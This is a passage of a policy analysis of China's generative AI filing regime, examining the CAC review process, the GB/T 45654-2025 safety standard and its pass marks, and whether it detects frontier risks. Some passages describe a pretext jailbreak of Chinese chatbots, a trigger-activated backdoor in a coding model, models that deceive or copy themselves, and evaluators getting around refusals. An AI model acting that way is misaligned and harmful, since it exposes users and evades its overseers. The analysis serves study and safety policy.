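- **A frontier safety policy.** The company would say in advance which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, it might promise to restrict access to any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen.
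- **Tests for catastrophic risk.** These would join the existing security assessment. The state could, for example, require developers of new frontier models to run a set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built.

Zhang and colleagues find a precedent in a February 2024 version of the test standard. In it, the committee told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks that companies must test for under the 2025 standard cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, but do not yet include these catastrophic risks.

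Supporters can point out that regulators have already reused their tools for new purposes. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the system "flexible and constantly evolving". He writes that it began with information control and that officials have since used the same tools for labeling, companion chatbots and the first safeguards on AI agents. The companion rules are the best example because they deal with psychological harm to users as well as forbidden speech.

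However, the committee would need a new way to set pass marks. Sheehan says a model must answer at least 90 percent of the sensitive questions "correctly". That threshold may be tolerable for political content, but a model that refuses 90 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon could still give an attacker everything they need in the other 10 percent.

The committee would also need instructions to look for such things, and recent work seems to focus on other risks. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that authorities have started building a state-led benchmark covering 31 risks, including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

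### Local offices that follow up

The CAC and its provincial offices can revisit a company after its product launches. Sheehan's best evidence comes from the agency's 2026 campaign against AI misuse. Although cyberattacks were not among the campaign's stated targets, he says it forced MiniMax, a leading developer, to add safeguards against generating malicious code. The CAC has thus already used its ordinary powers to demand protection against a cyber risk. Still, a safeguard against malicious code is similar to a content filter, and the case does not show that officials measured what MiniMax's models could do.

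Follow-up works well for content because officials can see it online, but they cannot see a customer using an API to break into a hospital's computer systems. To detect that, local offices would need usage logs, reports from the company and staff who can recognise an attack in them. The logging that Hogue-Spears proposes would provide usage logs for hosted models, but not for downloaded ones.

Chinese authorities can also act on non-content risks without using the filing system. In early 2026, they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. Zhang and colleagues describe the response as swift. But the restrictions applied to users in the state sector, who are much easier to control than everyone who might download the agent.

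### Open weights and scarce expertise

Hogue-Spears calls open-weight release the hardest decision for Beijing, because a company cannot recall weights and because open models are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad. Xu is less worried, because running the largest models takes so much hardware that he thinks governments could monitor the limited number of companies with enough computing power. Sheehan is not so sure, since North Korea or a wealthy criminal group could afford the hardware.

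Sheehan's own reply is that China could delay open release without ending it. The delay would give the country time to repair its systems, and officials could still say that China shares its technology. The leadership has left room for this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July 2026 speech Xi Jinping called for open source and, in his next point, for security and controllability. DeepSeek's new policy also requires separate internal approvals for hosted use and for open release, so a company can evidently decide on the two separately.

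A delay makes sense for cyberattacks because defenders can use the time to patch software. Schneider doubted that even a few months would be enough if new dangers kept appearing. The case for a delay is even weaker for biological weapons, since a country cannot protect its population against an unknown virus in three months. If a model could help someone make such a weapon, officials might have to keep its weights private indefinitely.

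The remaining concession is about expertise, since Sheehan says China has no equivalent of the American and British government institutes that test frontier models. It does have the China AI Safety and Development Association, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as mainly a voice in international discussions and not yet set up to do significant testing of its own.

Sheehan replies that Chinese regulators understand the technology much better than they did in 2022 because they have spent years writing tests and reviewing results. He also thinks American experts could safely share methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. Both points are reasonable, but the regulators have had about four years to learn how to test chatbots for content, and according to the forecasts ChinaTalk cites, a Chinese model as capable as Mythos is at most a few months away.

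## The case that review will stay tied to political control or yield to growth

Sceptics doubt that the filing system will become frontier regulation for two reasons. First, the CAC exists to control information, so its staff and habits may be poorly suited to judging risks from cyberattacks or pathogens. Second, China's leaders badly want the country's AI industry to succeed, so they may approve a dangerous model even if someone warns them.

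### A content regulator's tool

In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for spreading inappropriate material. ByteDance blamed its algorithm, which chose videos by popularity and each user's taste without judging whether they were good or true. The authorities told the company to add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang uses the episode to argue that Beijing regulates AI so actively mainly because it fears losing control over public discourse.

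The CAC then treated each new technology in much the same way. By Zhang's count, China has issued more than 30 rules on online content since 2011, and the CAC has been writing security assessments into its internet rules since 2017. When chatbots arrived, the CAC required an assessment for them too. Zhang concludes that these assessments concentrate on information control and neglect other parts of AI safety. She based this on a draft of the test standard, but the final version has the same starting point. According to its introduction, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the standard is aimed primarily at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

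Other risks get less attention before a launch. Asia Society gives the example of discrimination, which the Interim Measures forbid. But no outside body has to check a model for it, so companies largely audit themselves.

The CAC also measures its success by how it polices content. When it reported on its 2026 campaign against AI misuse, it counted deleted items and penalized accounts. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, the CAC also credited the big platforms with expanding their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations, and said that Beijing officials had pushed platforms to catch new variants of banned material. The CAC cannot similarly count the cyberattacks that a review prevented. If officials' careers depend on such totals, they have much more reason to hire people who understand banned content than to hire virologists.

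Content reviewers also learn quickly from their mistakes. If a chatbot insults Xi Jinping, screenshots spread within hours and the CAC can add the question that prompted the insult to its tests. A reviewer who overlooks a model's skill at designing pathogens may not learn of the mistake until an outbreak years later.

The agency has access to technical talent. TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen* (2024), a profile of the CAC's director, reports that one of the agency's research arms built a large language model in May 2024. People who can train a model could probably learn to test one for hacking skills. But they trained this one, nicknamed "Chat Xi PT", on Xi's political doctrine and other official literature.

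### Who would notice a dangerous model

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model closer to the American frontier than many analysts had expected. *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded that week, discusses whether Beijing could catch a much more dangerous successor before anyone could download it.

Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk staff writer, sees no system in the government for noticing that a new model is different from the last one. He doesn't think reviewers check for cyber or biological capabilities. He says the state would step in only if Moonshot told officials that its next model was unusually capable, the officials believed the company, and the leadership reversed its public support for open release.

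His colleague Lily Ottinger doubts that companies would volunteer this information. She concludes from her conversations with Chinese AI researchers that they intend to make their models exactly as safe as the law requires. They are short of computing power, and extra safety work uses it. If she is right, the system has a serious gap, because the state relies on companies to report dangers and the companies look only for those the state lists.

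A third staff writer, Irene Zhang, gives a reply similar to Sheehan's. She accepts that the formal tests leave out biology, but says the CAC is probably in close contact with the leading developers and very likely has some idea of what a model can do before its release. None of the three has described watching a review from the inside, so these are informed guesses. Even if Irene Zhang is right, officials would mostly know what a company chose to tell them and would not find a danger the company had missed.

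Chinese officials' priorities may be a bigger obstacle than their knowledge. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) describes unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts in which its writer has taken part. It reports that the Chinese side still talked mainly about American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance, human-like chatbots and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control. Some Chinese participants felt that their country already had a fairly complete system of AI rules, and asked why Washington, which lacked a basic federal framework, presented itself as the leader on safety.

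This is one participant's impression, and it may be out of date. Xi spoke in July about keeping AI under human control, and the minister of state security warned about Mythos in September. Neither statement shows that the CAC has changed what its reviewers look for.

### What the CAC gave up in 2023

The argument about growth starts with 2023, when the CAC wanted strict rules for generative AI but had to give up many of them within three months.

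Angela Zhang attributes this to the state's many interests in the industry. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so she thinks it has no strong commitment to strict regulation. American limits on chip exports made Beijing more anxious to catch up. The economy was also weak, with youth unemployment above 20 percent in June 2023. She reads the final Interim Measures as a signal to investors, courts and officials that supporters of AI development had won the argument inside the government.

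Some Chinese scholars present growth as a form of *anquan*. Zou and Zhang cite Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, who regards falling behind in technology as the greatest danger China faces. On this view, a regulator that delays a leading model makes the country less secure.

MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, published by a German think tank in August 2023, counts the measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, provide an English version of the April draft, which can be compared with AGORA's copy of the July text:

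| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Article 2) | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt (Article 2) |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Article 6) | Only services that can influence or mobilize the public; no timing given (Article 17) |
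| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Retraining after forbidden output | Within three months (Article 15) | Promptly correct the problem, with no fixed deadline, and report it (Article 14) |
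| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics (Article 19) | Warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and report them (Article 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover (Article 20) | None of its own (Article 21) |

#### Scope and assessments

MERICS and Angela Zhang both treat the exemption for work that is not public-facing as the most important concession. It covers hospitals, factories and universities as well as AI laboratories. But the change may be smaller than the English translation suggests, because the Chinese wording of the draft can also mean companies that develop or use generative AI to serve the public. Asia Society describes the exemption as a clarification.

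The draft would also have required every public service to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch. The final text narrowed this duty to influential services and dropped the word "before". But the CAC later built a system in which officials test those services before launch, which restored much of what the final text had removed. This makes it harder to infer weak regulation from the softer text.

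#### Accuracy and retraining

The draft's accuracy rule was almost impossible to obey, because language models sometimes invent facts and nobody can check billions of pieces of training text for truth. Angela Zhang says the final version moves towards a negligence standard, in which a company must take reasonable care but need not guarantee the result. This was a real concession, but a regulator with no sympathy for industry might also have made it.

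The three-month deadline was more practical but could have been very expensive, because a company might have had to retrain a large model outside its normal schedule whenever it found a new kind of forbidden answer. Asia Society adds that the company would also have had to keep correcting older models. The final text removed the deadline but added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. A similar duty to report dangerous capabilities would be valuable for frontier safety.

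#### Fines and misuse

The removal of the fines mattered least, because the maximum was 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), too little to worry a company like Baidu, and officials kept the power to suspend a service.

A smaller deletion matters more for frontier risk. Article 19 of the draft listed writing malicious software as a reason to cut off a user. The final article refers only to illegal activities, which probably still covers malware. But if the earlier wording had stayed, a CAC official who wanted to justify cyber tests in 2026 could have cited it.

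#### What stayed

The CAC's final text kept the bans on political content, including subversion and separatism, and added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. But it dropped the draft's broad ban on content that might upset the economic order.

This pattern supports both kinds of sceptic. The government relaxed rules that would have cost companies a lot but kept those that protected the party's authority. How firmly it would defend frontier safety rules depends on whether the leadership sees a dangerous model as a business problem or a threat to the state.

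### Easing and tightening since then

In August 2024, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing procedure for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. According to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), he also promised more support for Chinese chips, training data and home-grown models. He wanted companies to tighten their self-assessments, and he named personal data breaches, false information and intellectual property infringement as misuse risks. He also mentioned ideological security but, at least in Xinhua's account, not cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

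The government seems to have kept the promise. Beijing says it has halved its average filing time. The share of new approvals that went through application registration, the lighter route, also rose from 43 percent in 2025, based on MLex's totals, to 63 percent in September and October 2026. New models still need the full procedure, but most newly approved products now launch without it.

CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that a newer rule tightens review by requiring an expert ethics review of highly autonomous decision-making systems and of models that can influence or mobilize the public. But the authorities can exempt a project that already has regulatory approval in a relevant area. If a filing number counts as such an approval, a company could skip a review of its model's autonomy because the model had passed a test of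 its political answers.

There is also plenty of evidence that oversight is tightening. In December 2025, Zhuang promised closer oversight of AI safety under the next five-year plan, according to MLex's *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says* (2025). Bird & Bird's *China TMT* found that AI enforcement "significantly intensified" in the last two months of that year. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes a further increase in 2026, driven by labeling and rules for particular sectors. Yin and colleagues report that companion chatbots with a million registered users now need a CAC security assessment.

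The two trends are fairly compatible. The CAC has made ordinary products easier to launch and has become stricter about harms the public can see, such as deepfakes and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. A hidden capability is neither an ordinary product nor a visible harm, so the trends are weak evidence of how officials would treat it.

### Replies to the sceptics

Supporters of the filing system can accept that it began as censorship and still argue that the same procedure can serve safety, because a company has to submit its model before release whether the tester asks about Taiwan or malware. The CAC has also taken on work other than censorship before. In 2023, MERICS warned against seeing censorship as the only motive behind China's rules, since regulators were also concerned about addiction, scams and AI-generated drug prescriptions.

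This reply is more convincing about the review procedure than about the officials who run it. Officials could learn to regulate scams because they could read about victims. To judge whether a model helps with a biological weapon, they would need specialists, secure laboratories and tests that they could not safely publish. The CAC could get all of these from other parts of the state, but it would have to decide to before the first disaster.

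The reply to the argument from growth is that a government can be generous to homework chatbots and still be ruthless when it feels threatened. China's treatment of its technology companies supports this. On 2 November 2020, financial regulators published draft limits on online lending. The next day, Ant Group, the payments company, lost its stock market listing, which would have been the largest ever. Angela Zhang describes how the campaign then spread to e-commerce, ride-hailing and tutoring. The campaign wiped out more than a trillion dollars of market value in companies the government had encouraged.

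ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggests that a similar reversal could happen in AI if someone used a strong hacking model to steal and publish the Chinese leadership's secrets. He recalls that a 2012 New York Times story about money and elite politicians in China changed how officials thought about public access to foreign news. Irene Zhang describes a more drastic possibility, in which the state keeps an exceptionally capable model for its own use, partly nationalizes the company and allows only a weakened version to be sold. Schneider, Zakaria and Ottinger each gave this a 15 percent chance.

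Ottinger is less sure that Beijing would feel threatened by a model that can hack. The Chinese state has collected unpatched software flaws for years, she says, and believes it has domestic insurgents under control. She also thinks open release becomes more likely if American models are far ahead, because Chinese officials could then argue that the danger already existed.

This reply also has a timing problem. Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulators often let a problem grow until it is hard or expensive to fix, then act forcefully. Her examples include Covid-19, the energy shortages of 2021 and the property market. That approach worked against Ant Group because officials could stop its share sale before trading began, but they could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The reply holds only if the CAC's tests give Chinese leaders reason to be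 alarmed before a model is released.

### Where the views part

Supporters and sceptics agree that the CAC gets to see most important public chatbots before launch, and that it cares a great deal about political content. They disagree on four points that evidence can help to settle:

- **What the tests measure.** Supporters see a general safety examination that needs a few extra questions. Sceptics see a political examination whose results reveal almost nothing about hacking or biology.
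- **What review does to models.** Repeated testing and retraining could make Chinese models harder to misuse in general. It could also just teach them to avoid sensitive subjects while leaving their dangerous skills intact.
- **What review reaches.** Supporters mostly have large public services in mind. Sceptics point to research, internal use and downloadable models, where a dangerous capability might appear first.
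- **Whether frontier duties are becoming binding.** If Sheehan is right about how Chinese regulators work, today's frameworks and voluntary promises should gradually turn into requirements. If Angela Zhang is right about growth, they should stay voluntary wherever they would slow down a leading company.

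## What the required safety tests measure

Kapok, the hypothetical startup with a homework chatbot, has to test the chatbot and report the results before it can file its model. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to do this. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard in April 2025. TC260 led the drafting, with help from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and other companies that now have to pass the tests.

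The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended and has no legal force of its own. In practice, companies have little choice, because their self-assessment for filing must follow it, according to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Provincial offices often ask for more than the standard specifies, Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, citing advice that the technology company NetEase gave its clients in 2024. The draft standard specified 2,000 test questions, but NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000.

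Companies may hire an outside firm to run the tests, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost none did, so they mostly test their own models. Officials then run separate, unpublished tests during filing, which may or may not resemble the companies' tests.

### The 31 risks

The standard's first appendix sorts the risks into five groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" (8) | Subversion of the state; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or harm to social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content that laws prohibit |
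| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringement of intellectual property; breaches of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; harm to reputation; harm to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
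| Failures in sensitive services (2) | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that contain no gross error but don't help |

The last group mainly concerns services such as medical advice, psychological counselling and the control of critical infrastructure. The first two groups, called political and discrimination risks below, together contain 17 risks and get the most thorough testing.

### The checks Kapok has to run

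The final text sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum size | Pass mark | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No set sample; assessors review 10% of the records | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | 29 (all but the last group) |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% clean | All 31 |
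| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% clean | All 31 |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords: at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination risk | None; weekly updates | At least the 17 political and discrimination risks |
| Annotation rules for safety | None | Rules address the main risks | All 31 recommended |
| General test questions | Bank of 2,000: at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk. Samples of 1,000 for people and 1,000 for software | 90% clean in each sample | All 31 |
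| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500, with at least 20 for each risk; sample of 300 | Refuses at least 95% | At least the 17 political and discrimination risks |
| Questions the model must not refuse | Bank of 500, with at least 20 for each topic; sample of 300 | Refuses at most 5% | Ordinary questions on 13 topics |
| Monitoring after launch | None | Working systems and records | 29 for users' messages, plus technical attacks |
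| Retesting after important updates | None | A record of each assessment | Left to the company |

#### Training data and labels

Kapok first samples each possible source of training data, such as a website. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, it must not use that source. After collecting the data, it checks again, filters all of the data, and then tests what remains.

Assessors also check whether Kapok had permission to use the data:

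- **Open-source datasets:** licences for at least 10 percent of them.
- **Purchased data:** contracts and quality commitments for at least 10 percent of transactions.
- **Data Kapok collected itself:** collection records for at least 1,000 items. Assessors check 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden collection.
- **Users' messages:** authorisation for at least 10 percent of them or 1,000 items.
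- **Known personal information:** consent or another legal basis for at least 1,000 items or 10 percent of the data.
- **All training data:** at least 4,000 items checked for personal information, and at least 4,000 for sensitive personal information.

Every sampled item has to pass these permission checks, so one missing consent record is a failure, even though 160 items of forbidden content are acceptable in a sample of 4,000. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on data sources and intellectual property were hard to enforce in practice.

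The filtering could matter for frontier risk, because a model that isn't trained on descriptions of a dangerous technique is less likely to learn it. But while Kapok has to remove pornography and separatist essays, it could probably keep a virology paper with detailed laboratory methods.

The keyword library helps Kapok screen training data, users' messages and the chatbot's answers. At least 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords must concern political or discrimination risks, and the company can choose the rest.

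Kapok also needs two sets of annotation rules for its data labelers. One covers labels that make the chatbot more capable, and the other covers labels that make its answers safer. Different people must do the labeling and the reviewing, and assessors check at least 10 sets of task records to confirm this. A reviewer must approve every safety label. For the other labels, Kapok checks a sample from each batch and discards the whole batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content.

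#### The chatbot's answers

The general test measures whether the chatbot's answers contain any of the 31 risks. It uses the model's output before any separate filter has removed or changed an answer. This is a sensible choice for safety, since filters are easier to remove than the effects of training.

Kapok writes the questions itself and updates them at least monthly. At least 850 questions must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 280 have to cover the other 14. Kapok can divide the remaining 870 as it likes.

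Kapok then runs two tests of refusal. In the first, the chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal material. In the second, it must answer all other questions, so Kapok can't pass by making it refuse anything that mentions China. The second test covers 13 topics, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

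Bit Wise points out that these tests do not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. A chatbot might refuse a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but answer a user who claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise adds that such simple tricks do not work on Chinese chatbots on the market, but this is because companies do more than the question tests require.

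#### After launch

Once the chatbot is public, Kapok must watch for users who try to manipulate it and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Kapok also needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and a plan for emergencies. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, Kapok must retrain the model to fix it.

Kapok must also reassess the model after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define the word. In an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), TC260 told companies to file again with the authorities after such updates. The committee dropped that instruction four months later and asked only for an in-house assessment, which may help explain why the CAC's public list records so few changes to existing filings.

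### The missing clause on frontier risk

The October 2023 draft of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* did not mention frontier risk. The February 2024 version added a clause on long-term risks such as self-copying, malware and weapons. The clause, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite as a precedent, also urged caution about AI that could deceive people or modify itself.

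In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China published a draft that would turn the document into a national standard. The clause was gone. The final text did not restore it, although it did reverse or extend some of the draft's other changes:

| Subject | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | 2025 final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, self-copying, malware and weapons | Companies must pay attention | Absent | Absent |
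| List of 31 risks | Binding part of the document | For reference | For reference |
| 90% pass mark for answers | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
| Pass marks for refusals and filtered training data | Main text | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Safety annotation rules for all 31 risks | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Use of another company's model | Model must be filed | Absent | Absent |
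| Secure supply of chips and software | Required | Required | Absent |
| Backdoors | Absent | Watch for backdoor attacks through user input | Inspect the model regularly and fix any found |
| When to suspend a user | Three forbidden messages in a row or five in a day | Company sets the limit | Company sets the limit |

The contents page of the Chinese original confirms that both appendices are only informative (SAMR, the market regulator, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, 2025). The 90 percent mark is therefore one of the few numbers that the standard itself requires.

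The clause's removal matters less than it may seem, because the document had no concrete testing requirements for these risks, as Kwan Yee Ng noted in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI. A company could have satisfied the clause by writing that it was paying attention to the risks.

None of the published versions explains the deletion. The committee may have dropped the clause for drafting reasons, since the new version replaced the whole chapter containing it, and an instruction to pay attention is hard to mark as passed or failed. The committee may also have wanted to leave the subject to its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out that September and discusses frontier risks at length. Ng thought the framework might indicate what the final standard would contain, but the final standard included no tests for those risks.

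Some of the remaining provisions, such as those on backdoors, come close to testing for frontier risks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers, such as a coding model writing insecure code whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Looking for backdoors could reveal sabotage, and perhaps some kinds of deception. But the standard does not require testing whether a model deceives people for reasons of its own, or whether it could copy itself to another computer.

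Other gaps might be easier to fill. For now, a company can build a complete question bank without mentioning weapons or hacking. But the risk list is broad and companies write their own questions, so Kapok could write one about nerve agents and file it under national security, terrorism or harm to health. Officials could encourage this without changing the standard.

TC260's newer plans focus on other problems. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes two proposed standards that, unlike the current one, would be mandatory. One covers human-like companions, and the other covers AI agents. The agent standard would require limits on agents' permissions, human involvement in high-risk operations and a way to shut agents down in an emergency. These safeguards could limit the damage an agent does, but they would not measure how capable the underlying model is.

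### What a 90 percent pass mark can detect

Suppose that a share *p* of Kapok's answers to questions like those in its bank contain one of the 31 risks. It draws 1,000 questions and passes if no more than 100 answers are bad. If each question is an independent draw from a large bank, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of getting 100 or fewer bad answers:

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 100

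| True share of bad answers | Chance of passing one sample |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |
| 15% | Less than 0.01% |

This test measures the average answer quite well. A chatbot that gives bad answers 8 percent of the time almost always passes, and one that does so 12 percent of the time almost always fails. The result is even more precise if Kapok uses the smallest permitted bank, because the sample then contains half of all the questions.

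Kapok must also pass the software-graded test. If that test uses an independent sample and the software grades answers as people would, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 10 percent has a 28 percent chance of passing both tests. But the standard doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 11 percent has about a 60 percent chance of passing the human-graded test at least once in five tries.

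The bigger weakness is that an average can hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose Kapok's chatbot supports separatism whenever the subject comes up but otherwise answers perfectly. In the smallest permitted bank, 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, so about 25 of them appear in a sample of 1,000, and the chatbot scores about 97.5 percent.

The refusal test has a higher pass mark, but it might not catch the problem either. Only 20 of its 500 questions have to concern separatism, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and Kapok is allowed 15 failures. If the chatbot wrongly answers all the separatism questions and refuses all the others, it still passes about 95 percent of the time.

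Officials would very likely notice a chatbot that is unreliable about separatism, since that is one of the first things they would ask about, but they have no similar reason to notice one that is just as unreliable about pathogens.

#### Why rare dangers are different

Now suppose Kapok adds 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the chatbot gives useful help once in every 1,000 requests on average. The test has a 37 percent chance of finding no dangerous answers. If it finds one, the chatbot scores 99.9 percent and passes easily. But someone who sends 3,000 similar requests has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one useful answer.

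A larger sample would be more likely to include a dangerous answer, but the score would still not show how serious it was. The standard counts a rude remark about an occupation and working instructions for a nerve agent as one bad answer each.

These calculations also depend on the test questions resembling the requests that matter. If the bank has no questions about weapons, even a perfect score on a large sample doesn't show how the model would respond to requests about them.

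### What a capability evaluation does instead

A content test checks a model's answers to questions, while a capability evaluation aims to measure the most a model can do, usually on a task that would help a malicious user cause harm. A refusal counts as a pass on most content tests about forbidden material, but in a capability evaluation it doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the skill or has learned not to show it.

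To evaluate hacking, testers need to give the model a simulated network, tools and plenty of time to work. They also need to reduce or get around its refusals, let it try many times, and compare its results with what people can do without it. Before they start, they should decide which results would be serious enough to delay the release or restrict access.

A 5 percent rate of bad answers comfortably passes the general content test, but a 5 percent success rate at hacking could be alarming. If a model breaks into a network in 5 percent of its attempts, an attacker who lets it try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting in.

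Chinese researchers already know how to do this kind of work. The Concordia AI newsletter AI Safety in China describes PACEbench, a set of hacking tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions. Models must attack networks of several computers with uncertain targets and real defences, and some attacks require exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. Seven leading models solved some simple tasks in 2025, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat.

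That conclusion was outdated within months, when Claude Mythos appeared. A failed attack can also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. A single examination before launch is therefore not enough, and evaluators have to repeat the tests as models and methods improve.

In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It checked both whether the models refused malicious requests, as a content test would, and whether the code they wrote worked. Non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk.

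A regulator can learn much more about hacking from these figures than from a 90 percent score on the general questions. But the figures don't measure how much the models helped, because an amateur might have found similar code online. To measure that, testers could give two groups the same task and let only one use the model.

CAICT has noted that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. It began to change its own tests in February 2026. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these new subjects. The benchmark is also separate from the standard that companies use for filing, so Kapok could receive its filing number without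 taking any of these tests.

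## Whether reviewed models are safer or only more censored

The filing tests leave out most frontier risks, but a model that has learned to refuse to promote separatism might also be more likely to refuse to help make a nerve agent. If so, today's political review would already make models somewhat safer.

To find out, researchers have to measure two things in the same models: how they handle political questions and how they handle dangerous ones.

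### How Chinese chatbots censor politics

A chatbot may avoid a question about Beijing in June 1989 because of its training or because of a separate keyword filter. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* reports that the filter makes the user restart the conversation when a sensitive word appears in a question or an answer. The internet security company Qihoo 360 showed its keyword filter to the public when it launched a language model.

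To see which method a company uses, a researcher can ask different versions of its model the same questions. Chinese companies often publish their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Anyone can run these models without the company's filters.

| Version | What shapes its political answers |
|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | The training data |
| Downloaded chat model | The training data and later training in approved answers |
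| The company's own app | Both of these, plus filters |

If the app refuses a question that the downloaded chat model answers, the refusal comes from the app's filter. If the chat model also refuses but the base model does not, the refusal comes from the training done after the base model.

Counting only refusals would miss a lot of censorship. A chatbot can answer a question about Xinjiang by repeating the Chinese government's position, so researchers also have to check whether the answers are true and complete. They should ask in both Chinese and English, since a model may have learned different answers in each. They also need comparison questions about other governments, because some chatbots avoid politics in general.

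ChinaTalk concludes that training and filters together have let regulators steer chatbots towards the values Beijing prefers. State pressure therefore changes what the public gets to read about politics. But a keyword filter is unlikely to reduce frontier risk much. Someone trying to grow a virus may ask why a cell culture keeps dying, and that question would contain no forbidden words.

### How well models refuse dangerous requests

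Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is the broadest Chinese effort to measure such risks. It started in 2025 with models from 15 developers around the world and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia AI scores a model's capabilities and the safety of its behavior separately, and also publishes a risk index.

*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarizes the first results, from the third quarter of 2025. Many models had weak safeguards:

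| Test | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests (SciKnowEval) | 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests | 35% of models refused fewer than half |
| Harmful biology requests (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% of models refused more than 80% | 35% of models refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry requests (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% of models refused more than 80% | 25% of models refused fewer than 40% |
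| Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods (StrongReject) | 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 | 20% of models scored below 60 |

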